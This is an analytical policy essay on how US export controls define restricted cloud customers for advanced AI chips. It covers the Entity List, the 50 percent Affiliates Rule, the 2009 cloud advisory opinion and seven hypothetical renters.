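# Who counts as a restricted cloud customer: the Entity List, ownership tests and the scope of US limits on foreign cloud use

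## Renting computing power and the question of who the customer is

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, arguing that the chips could help China modernize its armed forces. Because the restriction applied to the chips as goods, a Chinese firm that could not buy them could still pay the owner of a data center in another country to run its work on the same chips and send back the results. McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, that Chinese companies could use advanced chips remotely despite the limits on physical sales.

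A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 limits some of these rentals, and a bill in Congress would permit wider limits. Any such limit has to define which customers it covers. It could cover firms that the government has named on a list, firms that those named firms own, firms with headquarters or a parent company in China, or every firm outside the United States. Companies set up subsidiaries abroad, take on minority investors, move their head offices and rent through middlemen, and the definition determines whether a firm in one of these positions may rent.

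### What a cloud renter buys

A cloud renter is a firm that pays to use computing power over a network without taking possession of the machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard US government description. It describes customers as having on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, which they can take up and give back quickly with little effort from the provider.

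Cloud services come in several forms. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program that the provider runs. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processors and storage and runs its own software on them. The dispute over AI chips is mostly about IaaS, because a firm that wants to build its own AI model needs to run its own code on many processors.

Training a model means running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data until the model's internal numbers give good results. A company can buy chips to do this, but it then also needs a building, electricity, cooling and engineers, and it keeps the chips afterwards. It can instead rent computing power by signing a contract with a provider, uploading its code and data, running the calculations for some weeks on chips that stay in the provider's racks, and downloading the finished model.

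A company may well end up with the same model whether it buys chips or rents them, but a government or supplier has more control over rented chips later. A provider can cut off a renter in an afternoon, while a buyer can move a chip, resell it or use it for years out of sight. In principle, rentals should be easier to police than sales, but only if the provider knows who is renting and why, and often it does not. A sale leaves a shipping record with a consignee and an address, whereas a rental leaves an account, a contract and a payment. These may be under different names, none of which has to belong to the firm that ends up with the model.

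### The rules on buying chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US Commerce Department's export controls. It enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern the movement of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology (technical information). An export takes an item out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end user or end use within a foreign country.

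Latham & Watkins' guide *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that BIS's jurisdiction under the EAR covers all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. It also covers foreign-made items with enough US content and certain foreign products made with US technology or software. This last group matters for AI chips, many of which are designed by American firms and made in Taiwan. Such a chip in a Malaysian data center can remain under BIS's jurisdiction no matter who owns the building.

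Where the EAR require a license, the sender must get permission from BIS before the item moves. BIS announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or judge applications case by case. Many of the rules apply only to a person with "knowledge" of some fact, such as who will use the item. Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, so a seller who strongly suspects the truth is not protected by avoiding questions.

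In October 2022, BIS required licenses to export advanced AI chips and computers containing them to China, and it further restricted items for Chinese supercomputers. A year later, it revised these controls and replaced a performance measure that companies had found ambiguous with total processing performance, or TPP (BIS, 2023). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000.

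In the 2023 revision, BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries and began to consider where a buyer's company was based as well as where the chips were going. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's group of countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that D:5 includes China and that US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement applies even when the firm itself is somewhere else. A Beijing company therefore cannot avoid the control on purchases by having the chips delivered to its office in Singapore.

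A firm "barred from buying" chips can still get them with a license, which BIS may refuse. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and below.

### Why renting was not an export

None of this applied to rentals, and the reason goes back to a 2009 advisory opinion from BIS, a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply to particular facts. In October 2008 someone had asked BIS about cloud computing and grid computing, an older arrangement in which a customer's program runs across a loose group of computers in different places. The inquirer explained that the provider could not see what application the customer was running.

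BIS (2009) reasoned that providing computing capacity is a service not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends controlled software or non-public instructions to the user, it has exported those items and the usual rules apply to them, but the computing service remains outside the EAR.

BIS told the inquirer that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, since it was selling something the EAR did not regulate. BIS also said that the provider was generally not the "exporter" of whatever the user produced on the machines, because the user gets the main benefit of sending those results abroad. It acknowledged that the user could not be the exporter either, because the EAR reserve that term for a person in the United States.

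Limits on remote use already existed by then. A license exception allowed companies to ship certain computers abroad without an individual license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access them in person or over a network. BIS said in 2009 that this condition still applied where one could identify who was using which computer. It did not apply to a cloud that spread work across many machines, because nobody could tell which machines a given user had reached. That described a general-purpose cloud fairly well, but it fits a large AI training job less well, since providers commonly reserve a particular block of chips for one customer for weeks.

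Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to a question about online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. When a foreign user sends data to the cloud and gets processed data back, technology might cross a border, but the software does not. The inquirer had also asked about certain encryption programs, for which the EAR treated downloads by foreign government users differently from downloads by private ones. BIS answered that it had no basis for requiring a license when those government users ran the programs on a server in the United States, because no software was exported.

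Latham & Watkins point out that the opinions in these letters are specific to their facts, cover the duties of providers but not users, and were never meant as a complete set of rules for the cloud. Still, companies relied on them, and they contain no exception for powerful chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the hardware would have required a license.

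In practice, a data center company with no Chinese parent would buy advanced chips for a site in a country to which sellers could ship them freely. It would then rent time on the chips to an AI lab in Beijing, which used them to build its model. The license requirement on sales to Chinese firms did not apply, because the lab had not bought or taken delivery of any chips. The data center company needed no license for the rental either, because it was selling a service.

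The data center could be in the United States. In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that export controls did not stop a Chinese cloud company from buying controlled chips for a data center in Virginia, because the chips would stay in the country. It also cited a press report alleging that at least one Chinese firm of concern had already got around the October 2022 controls through a cloud provider.

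When BIS revised the chip controls in October 2023, it published its reply to a commenter who had warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers abroad. The commenter had also asked how this was consistent with the earlier advisory opinions. BIS said it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response. It asked the public what new requirements might be justified for customers who use IaaS to develop large AI models, and how a provider would identify those customers. It also asked how to define a company's headquarters, and whether sellers could get the information needed to apply the definition.

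There is some dispute about whether the rentals of those years were lawful. In the November 2026 rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese firms had used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls those assertions significant but contestable. Wiley reads the new rule as materially narrowing the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

### What a restriction can attach to

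If computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, a government that wants to limit rentals must regulate something else or change the law. It can restrict the chips that go to the data center, the help that Americans give, or the service itself. The same definition of a restricted customer can have quite different effects depending on which it chooses.

BIS cannot treat the rental of computing power as an export, but it can treat the delivery of chips to a foreign data center as one, and it can make the license depend on who will use the data center. This approach needs no new theory of jurisdiction, and it reaches foreign providers that employ no Americans, so long as they want chips that are subject to the EAR. BIS took a first step with its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued as an update to its earlier advisory opinions.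 As Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains, a company might need a license to send chips to a foreign IaaS provider if it knew both that the provider would use them to train models for firms headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau and that the model was for a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction use or user. This test is demanding, and a Beijing lab that openly trains a general-purpose chatbot would not obviously meet it.

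BIS has since used the same approach more broadly. Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, applicants must give BIS a list of remote users in China and several other countries, and the recipient of the chips must screen out unauthorized users. The remote access rule of November 2026 also regulates access by controlling the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the license requirement to exports, reexports and in-country transfers to the data centers concerned.

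Controls on chips are hard to apply to cloud customers because a chip is delivered once but may serve hundreds of customers over its life, most of them unknown at delivery. BIS has responded, in the 2025 statement and again in 2026, by treating some later changes of use as transfers that need a separate license. The controls are also limited by geography. When an American seller ships a chip to a data center in Virginia, the chip does not leave the country, so there is no export on which to place a condition.

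The EAR also restrict the support that "US persons" may give, even where no regulated item is involved. According to CSET, US persons are US citizens anywhere in the world, permanent residents, US companies, and any person or company located in the United States. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned that a cloud provider would need a license if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons work. The 2025 statement applied the same limit to AI training with a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. Support covers a broad range of activities, including shipping, transmitting, facilitating a shipment and performing a contract, according to Crowell & Moring, another law firm.

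In 2023 CSET considered whether BIS could use these controls to stop cloud providers from giving any user in China access to advanced chips. It concluded that BIS arguably had the authority but should not use it, and its reasons are persuasive. A foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not a US person if it is a separate company, though its American employees are. Foreign providers could take Americans off their China sales teams and keep serving customers there. No other country had an equivalent control, so American firms would bear most of the burden. Liability also depended on what providers knew, and they did not have to record where their customers were or which chips those customers used.

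The most direct approach is to require a license for remote access itself. The requirement would apply even if no chip moved and no American took part, and it would cover a data center in Virginia in the same way as one in Malaysia. The EAR have not so far provided a legal basis for this, which is why the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) in January 2026. Until such a bill becomes law, BIS has to restrict remote access indirectly, through controls on chips and on what Americans do.

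The choice of what to control also determines who has to find out about the customer. If the control is on chips, the duty falls first on the exporter, who may be several contracts away from the eventual renter. If it is on support, the duty falls on any American involved in the deal. A control on the service would most naturally fall on the provider, which at least has the customer's account.

### Seven renters

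Definitions of this kind are easiest to judge on particular cases. Consider seven hypothetical firms that each want to rent several thousand advanced chips for three months. Six plan to train a general-purpose AI model, and the seventh plans to pass the capacity on to someone who will. None has mentioned military work. One is on the Entity List, BIS's list of named foreign parties to whom companies may not send specified items without a license.

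| Renter | Description |
|---|---|
| A | An AI firm in Shanghai, on the Entity List |
| B | A Singapore firm; A owns 60 percent of it |
| C | An AI lab in Beijing, not on the Entity List |
| D | A Singapore firm whose founders moved there from China; Chinese investors own 40 percent, and A holds half of that stake |
| E | A French AI firm with no Chinese owners |
| F | A reseller with Malaysian owners, which sublets its capacity to C |
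| G | A company incorporated in Delaware; A owns all of it |

A provider that reads only the order form will find B and D hard to tell apart. Both give a Singapore address and neither is on any list, but A holds a clear majority of B and only a fifth of D. The form also won't show that the founders moved from China, or name C when it rents through F. G has an American address and is incorporated in the United States, but it may take instructions from Shanghai.

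## Customers named on the Entity List

The narrowest way to define restricted cloud customers is to list them by name. BIS has kept such a list for shipments since February 1997, when it created the Entity List to address nuclear proliferation. BIS has since widened the grounds for listing, as it explains in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025).

A name-only test for rentals would use the Entity List. A provider would need a license to rent advanced chips to a listed firm, but not to anyone else. Firm A, the Shanghai company, is listed, so it would fail the test. Before November 2026, A could still rent the chips, because a listing restricts the goods, software and technology that others may send to a firm, but not the services they sell it.

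### How a firm gets on and off

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by the Department of Commerce, decides who goes on the Entity List. State, Defense and Energy also have seats, joined by the Treasury where appropriate. Any member agency can propose a change, and the committee reviews the list every year, according to BIS. Under the procedures BIS sets out in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a firm by majority vote. Removing a firm or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a firm on the list even if all the others want it removed.

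BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, a section of the EAR, sets the legal standard. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a firm has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The section's examples include supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons, obstructing an official check on how a firm uses American goods, and conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR. A firm can meet the standard through no fault of its own, for instance if its government persistently refuses to let US officials carry out their checks.

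In November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, several of them belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, in which BIS relied on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place.

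The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS make these changes without prior notice or public comment, so a firm may first learn of its listing when the rule appears. BIS (2008) wrote into the regulations a listed firm's right to ask the committee in writing to remove it or modify its entry. BIS's answer is the agency's final decision. In November 2025, BIS (2025) removed one entity in China and six aliases of another from the list after reviewing additional information.

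### What an entry contains

Each entry gives a name, any known aliases, one or more addresses, the items that require a license and the policy BIS will apply to license applications. The eCFR's *Control Policy*, the government's continuously updated online text of this part of the EAR, includes an entry for a Huawei laboratory in Dubai. The entry lists an alternative name, requires a license for "all items subject to the EAR" and sets a presumption of denial, which BIS says is the most common policy on the list.

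If a firm's listing covers "all items," an American company needs a license to send that firm an ordinary office printer as well as an AI chip. The exceptions that let companies ship many goods without an individual license are almost entirely unavailable under BIS's general rules for the list.

BIS can also list an address without a name if several listed firms share it or if BIS does not know who is operating there. The license requirement then applies to every entity that uses the address. This helps against shell companies, which are easy to rename but often share an office. It can also restrict uninvolved companies at the same address.

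An ordinary listing covers only items subject to the EAR, which may not include a foreign-made product. Some entries carry a numbered footnote that extends the listing to more foreign products made with US technology or software when they are going to the listed firm. Footnote 1 appears on entries for Huawei, footnote 3 is part of the controls on Russia and Belarus, and footnote 5 covers chipmaking equipment. For firms with footnote 4, BIS also refers exporters to its separate restrictions on supercomputers and chip production.

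The footnotes do little to restrict cloud rentals. They widen the range of goods that nobody may send to a listed firm without a license, but a firm can rent cloud computing without being sent any goods.

### Why a listed firm could still rent

Suppose that in 2025 firm A wanted to rent several thousand advanced chips in Malaysia for three months. A local data center company with no Chinese parent would order the chips, and the seller would check the parties to the sale against the Entity List. A license is required if a listed firm is a purchaser, intermediate consignee (such as a forwarding agent), ultimate consignee or end-user, as BIS (2020) clarified. The Malaysian company would be the purchaser and the ultimate consignee. Since it was not on the list, the chips could go to Malaysia without a license.

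A would then rent time on the chips. BIS treats computing capacity as a service, so nobody would be exporting, reexporting or transferring an item at this point, and there would be no such transaction for A to be a party to.

The EAR define an end-user as the person abroad who receives *and* ultimately uses an item. A uses the chips but never receives them, so it does not meet this definition, even if the Malaysian company already had A's order when it bought them.

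Listed firms used cloud services to get around the chip controls. In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips, which the October 2022 controls prevented it from buying.

A listing could still interfere with some rentals. A's entry covers even ordinary software, so a provider would need a license to send A a non-public program to install on A's own computers. An American provider might also turn A away out of caution, particularly if BIS had listed A for military work. But a foreign provider that only accepted A's code and returned the results had little reason to refuse.

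The Entity List works much better against providers than against renters. A data center company needs chips to rent out, and anyone who wants to send chips to Megaspeed now needs a license that BIS will presumably deny. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access also mentions Entity List designation as a possible consequence for foreign persons involved in evading the new limits. That is a real deterrent for a company that plans to keep buying chips, but a weaker one for a company that already has all the chips it needs, since a listing does not take them away.

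### The 2023 proposal to restrict military and security users

In 2023 researchers at CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined a way to restrict particular cloud customers directly. CSET described the goal as stopping US cloud providers from serving military, security or intelligence users in China, or supporting their work. The restriction would cover any chip, however old, and would apply, for example, to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and to companies complicit in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It would rest legally on the EAR's control on "support" by US persons.

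Since January 2021 US persons have needed a license to support "military-intelligence" users, a term that covers the intelligence arms of foreign militaries but not the militaries as a whole. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS authority over support for foreign military, security or intelligence services, but BIS had not yet added that authority to its regulations.

In the researchers' hypothetical examples, an American employee of Baidu's cloud business in Beijing would need a license to sell computing time to the intelligence bureau of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. BIS also had the authority to require a license for sales to the rest of the PLA, but had not done so. The same rules would apply to an American employee of the French provider OVHcloud selling time at a data center in Indonesia.

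In July 2024, BIS proposed a rule on US persons' support for military and intelligence users. Two years later, the general prohibition in the eCFR still covered only support for weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military-intelligence users. A firm does not fall under this prohibition just because it is on the Entity List. An American engineer may help a listed firm train a commercial chatbot, as long as the engineer sends the firm no controlled item and does not know that the work may benefit a prohibited use or user.

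The proposal was attractive because its target was narrow. CSET had found that a control on every user in China was neither feasible nor wise, but it thought that one aimed at problematic actors might be more practical. Congress had already granted the authority, and nobody would have to show that a particular chip had crossed a border.

The researchers acknowledged that foreign providers could escape this control as easily as one covering every user in China, and that providers would still have no duty to find out who their customers were. They added that allied governments might disagree about which companies were complicit in military or security work, which would make a joint control hard to arrange. They also said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian and military bodies to share technology, made it "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese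 entity was purely commercial.

The last of these problems seems to me the most serious for a control based on what users do, and it is the one published names could ease.

If BIS identified customers with ties to the army, providers would not have to judge those ties themselves. BIS can already inform US persons, individually or in a published notice, that a specific activity needs a license. But it can do so only where the activity could involve the weapons or military-intelligence support that the rules already prohibit, so it could not name an AI lab merely because the lab was Chinese and capable.

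CSET later became more doubtful about restricting rentals at all. It advised against controls on US companies that provide IaaS to Chinese customers in a comment on the October 2023 chip rule. It argued that few Chinese firms were likely to seek controlled chips through American providers as long as the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world remained fairly small. It also argued that a control would push customers to foreign providers, speed up China's efforts to supply itself and reduce US visibility into Chinese AI development. CSET still named a control on "concerning end users" as one of two options if BIS went ahead, but warned that either would depend heavily on how well providers checked their customers.

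### The case for a published list

Anyone can check a published list in advance to see whom it covers. A provider in Malaysia can look up a customer's name without studying the customer's shareholders or guessing what BIS thinks of its business. The customer also knows whether it is listed, and can plan around the restriction or contest it.

Checking names is also cheap, because the US government publishes a Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with several others, and software can compare it with a provider's accounts. When BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends the limits to firms that listed parties own, it acknowledged that investigating ownership may take more time and money than screening names. The difference could be large for a cloud company with many small customers.

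Naming firms is also arguably fairer than a test based on nationality, because the committee must have specific facts about a firm to list it, and the firm can answer them. A nationality test restricts even a company that has done nothing wrong, which can then escape the restriction only by moving or changing owners. The protection for listed firms is modest, because the committee can act on risk alone and must be unanimous to reverse itself. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the seven companies in the November 2026 rule, as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba has had a specific accusation to dispute, though only after the listing. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous", denies any diversion of restricted chips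 and plans to "seek all legal avenues".

### How the list has worked in practice

Listing a company by name can leave out its subsidiaries, as happened with Inspur Group, a large Chinese maker of servers and provider of cloud services. After BIS listed the parent company in 2023, chip suppliers and their advisers tried to work out whether they also had to stop supplying its subsidiaries, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. About two years later, in March 2025, BIS listed six of the subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, for contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that some of the six had helped the group get around the 2023 listing.

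BIS has described the use of new companies to avoid Entity List restrictions as a general problem. It frequently had to publish new rules to add affiliates of listed firms, which could then create more companies. This workaround is even easier for a cloud renter than for a chip buyer, because the new company needs only an account and a means of payment, not a warehouse or delivery address.

The same March 2025 action covered the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. BIS listed it with 11 other entities for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users in China with "close ties to the country's military-industrial complex", as quoted in OODA Loop's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. Two months earlier, BIS had listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, saying its AI research advanced China's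 military modernization. These cases suggest that the legal standard can cover a civilian AI developer when BIS is willing to connect its work to the military. Neither listing prevented the developer from renting chips abroad.

The US government may hold off on listing a company even after the interagency committee has approved the addition. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, the committee in 2025 approved adding DeepSeek (one of China's best-known AI labs), the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. As of June 2026, the Trump administration had not listed them because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. The committee's vote had led to no restriction or public notice.

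The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which a 2021 defense law requires it to publish annually until the end of 2030 (Department of Defense, 2026). Alibaba and Baidu were on the June 2026 version and strongly rejected the description, according to Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*. Being on the Pentagon's list does not trigger the Entity List's license requirement. A rental limit from Congress or BIS covering companies on either list would bring in some of the largest Chinese cloud companies, but the two lists serve different purposes and rest on different legal tests.

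| Organization | Main business | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, AI chips, cloud | On the Entity List |
| Inspur Group | Servers, cloud | On the Entity List since 2023; six subsidiaries added in March 2025 |
| Zhipu | Language models | On the Entity List since January 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of AI | AI research | On the Entity List since March 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Language models | Not on the Entity List as of June, despite the committee's approval |
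| Alibaba | Cloud, language models, online retail | Singapore subsidiary Apex added to the Entity List in November; parent on the Pentagon's list |
| Baidu | Search, cloud, language models | On the Pentagon's list |

A name-only test would treat close competitors differently. A cloud provider would need a license to rent chips to Zhipu, but not to rent the same chips to DeepSeek, which was not on the Entity List as of June 2026. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to punish or contain particular firms for their conduct, but a test meant to limit the computing power available to China's best AI developers would miss some of the most important ones.

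A delay in listing a customer matters more for rentals than for most exports. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to the government timeline that Bot Mutiny summarizes. BIS listed the company 17 months later. A renter could complete several three-month training runs in that time, and it would keep the models after being listed.

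### Which of the seven renters the test covers

A name-only test covers only one of the seven, A. B is a separate company with its own name, so A's 60 percent stake does not bring it under A's entry. C is an unlisted lab, so under this test it can rent directly or through F. D and E are not on the list either, which is presumably the intended result for E but is disputed for D.

BIS could respond by listing more of these companies. It could add B if specific facts pointed to a risk that B would pass chips or other goods to A, and it could add F for conduct that risked violating the EAR. It may also tell individual exporters that they need a license to supply a company that appears to be a front for a listed firm. BIS would have to find the company before taking any of these steps, and under a name-only test the company could keep renting until then.

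The Entity List cannot apply to G. The EAR do not allow BIS to use its general listing power against a US person, and a company incorporated in Delaware is a US person even if a Shanghai firm on the Entity List owns all its shares.

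## Subsidiaries and the 50 percent ownership test

A test that checks only names leaves out firm B, even though A owns 60 percent of it. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which treated firms like B the same as A for shipments of goods. The rule was in force for six weeks before the US government suspended it under a trade deal with China.

### The legally distinct standard

While the rule is suspended, BIS applies its older "legally distinct" standard. Under this standard, an Entity List entry covers the named firm and any part of it in the same country that is not a separate legal entity, such as a branch that trades under another name. It does not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS lists the subsidiary too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* traces the standard to an answer on BIS's website, which said affiliates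 of listed companies were not "per se" restricted.

Before the Affiliates Rule, even a branch could fall outside an entry if it was in another country. BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. An exporter could supply that office without a license unless BIS had also listed the office or the exporter had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. Only three entries on the list applied worldwide.

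Sayari's *BIS50* (2025), published by a company that sells corporate ownership data, describes two firms that the standard did not restrict. Harxon, a Chinese satellite communications company, made more than 60 shipments to Russian buyers of goods that the US and its allies try to keep from Russia's arms makers. BIS listed Harxon's majority owner, Beijing BDStar, in May 2024 but did not list Harxon. The other, Latamfiberhome, makes fiber optic cable in Ecuador. The English version of its website gives no sign of foreign ownership, but company records show that Fiberhome, a Chinese firm on the Entity List since 2020, owns 51 percent of it.

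A listed firm can also create a new company after its listing. According to Kharon, another seller of ownership data, the AI chip designer Shanghai Biren Technology formed two subsidiaries after BIS had listed it and several affiliates by name, and neither new subsidiary was restricted. Matt Axelrod, who used to run export enforcement at BIS, told Kharon that it was "easy" for a listed company to set up a subsidiary outside the list.

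### What the Affiliates Rule counts as ownership

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign entity that listed firms own "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate, 50 percent or more". A 50-50 joint venture between a listed firm and an unlisted one is therefore covered.

The test is based on ownership, not control. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports BIS's answer that the rule does not cover a company that listed firms control but in which they own less than half. Restrictions under the rule also pass only from owner to subsidiary. BIS's guidelines advise caution in dealing with a listed firm's parent but do not automatically restrict it. The listing of Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, would therefore extend to companies that Apex owns but not to Alibaba.

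In a chain of companies, the ownership test starts with the listed firms and works down. If restricted firms together hold at least 50 percent of a company, that company becomes restricted too, and its holdings in other companies then count in full. The restricted owners can be listed firms, unlisted firms that are restricted because of their own owners, or both.

Suppose A owns 60 percent of B, which makes B restricted, and B owns 50 percent of a third firm. The third firm is then restricted too, although A's economic share of it, meaning the part of its profits that would ultimately belong to A, is only 60 percent of 50 percent, or 30 percent. One of the rule's worked examples confirms that the economic share does not matter. Two listed companies hold 35 and 15 percent of a firm that owns half of another. BIS treats both firms as restricted, although the listed companies' combined economic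 share of the second is only 25 percent.

The same method can leave out a firm in which A has a larger economic interest. If A owns 49 percent of a holding company that owns all of an AI lab, A's economic share of the lab is 49 percent, but neither the holding company nor the lab is covered.

| Who owns the firm | Stake that counts | Listed owners' economic share | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B owns 50 percent; A owns 60 percent of B | 50 percent | 30 percent | Yes |
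| A holding company owns 100 percent; A owns 49 percent of the holding company | None | 49 percent | No |
| A and another listed firm own 25 percent each | 50 percent | 50 percent | Yes |
| A owns 20 percent and B owns 30 percent | 50 percent | 38 percent | Yes |
| A owns 49 percent directly; a company in which A has a 49 percent stake owns the other 51 percent | 49 percent | 74 percent | Probably not |

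The third row follows from the rule's first example, where BIS notes that it doesn't matter how the listed owners divide the 50 percent.

The last row is less certain because the rule does not define "indirectly". The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), whose sanctions rule BIS copied, counts an indirect stake only if it passes through companies that are themselves at least 50 percent owned by sanctioned persons. Under OFAC's definition, the intermediate company's 51 percent is not counted, and A can keep about three-quarters of the economic interest without making the firm restricted. BIS could avoid this result by multiplying the percentages along each chain, but using only that method would contradict its own example of the firm with a 25 percent economic share.

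### Which owners and firms the rule covers

Owners count toward the 50 percent threshold if they are on the Entity List, BIS's Military End-User List or part of OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). The Military End-User List names firms that may not receive certain goods because of their military ties. SDNs are people and organizations whose property the United States has frozen, and only those sanctioned under certain programs count. Simpson Thacher (2025) identifies these programs, which concern Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, terrorism, weapons proliferation, drug trafficking and international crime. Stakes held by owners on different lists are added together.

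BIS left its Unverified List, which names firms whose use of American goods it could not check, out of the 50 percent test because the reason for listing one company may not apply to its subsidiaries. It also left out people and firms under denial orders, which take away export privileges, because it can already extend an order to related parties through a separate procedure after giving them notice. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies does not count either, so its inclusion of Alibaba and Baidu would not restrict their subsidiaries under this test. An address on the Entity List does not count as an owner, so if BIS has listed an office building but not a company inside it, the test does not cover that company's subsidiaries elsewhere.

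The rule applies only to foreign companies, so it does not cover G, the Delaware company that A owns outright. But it would probably cover a foreign subsidiary of G, since A would still own it indirectly.

BIS also used the rule to extend every Entity List entry to the listed firm's branches in all foreign countries. A sales branch in Malaysia, for example, would be restricted along with its head office. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers found this change in a table in BIS's explanation of the rule and asked readers whether it also appears in the regulations themselves.

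A company with several listed owners is subject to the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them. In BIS's first example, the owner with 35 percent needs a license for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews its applications with a presumption of denial. The owner with 15 percent needs a license for a narrower set of items, and BIS reviews its applications case by case. The company they own is subject to the first owner's restrictions, and would be even if the stakes were reversed. If one owner qualifies for a license exception and another does not, the company cannot use the exception.

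A company covered by the rule can ask BIS to change its owner's entry to exclude the company. The interagency committee can grant the request if it finds no significant risk that the company will pass goods to the listed owner.

### When the seller cannot find out who owns a customer

The rule makes exporters responsible for finding out who owns their customers. BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to its guidance for exporters. If an exporter has "knowledge" that a foreign customer has a listed owner, it must determine what percentage the listed owners hold. If it cannot, it must get a license before shipping, unless a license exception applies. The application must name the listed owners and explain how the exporter tried to find the percentage.

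An exporter can violate Entity List restrictions without knowing that its customer has a listed owner, because BIS enforces them under strict liability. Knowledge affects only the size of the penalty. If a Singapore distributor turns out to belong to a listed Chinese group through three holding companies, the exporter has committed a violation even if it checked the distributor's ownership and found no listed owner.

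BIS treats a listed firm's significant minority stake in a buyer, or board members shared by the two, as a red flag, and tells exporters to make sure the goods are not really going to the listed firm. If A, the listed firm, owns 20 percent of D, a sale to D might well raise this red flag, though BIS does not define "significant".

Exporters can get a ruling on ownership by applying for a license. If BIS finds that listed firms own less than half of the customer, it returns the application and notes that no license is required. ArentFox Schiff raises two questions that are left open in the rule: what happens if BIS cannot determine the percentage either, and how much checking BIS expects from an exporter with no reason for suspicion.

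### The Treasury rule that BIS copied

Under its 50 percent rule, OFAC has for many years treated a company as sanctioned if people or firms on the SDN list together own half or more of it, even if the company itself is not on the list. BIS said it chose the same threshold because exporters had already built it into their compliance programs.

The two rules have different consequences for a cloud renter. Treasury sanctions prohibit Americans from all transactions that involve a blocked person's property, whether for goods or services. An American cloud provider therefore generally cannot rent computing power to a company owned by SDNs without OFAC's permission. The Affiliates Rule applies Treasury's ownership test to restrictions on shipments, so it does not prohibit the provider from renting to a company like B. Being on the Entity List does not by itself make a firm an SDN.

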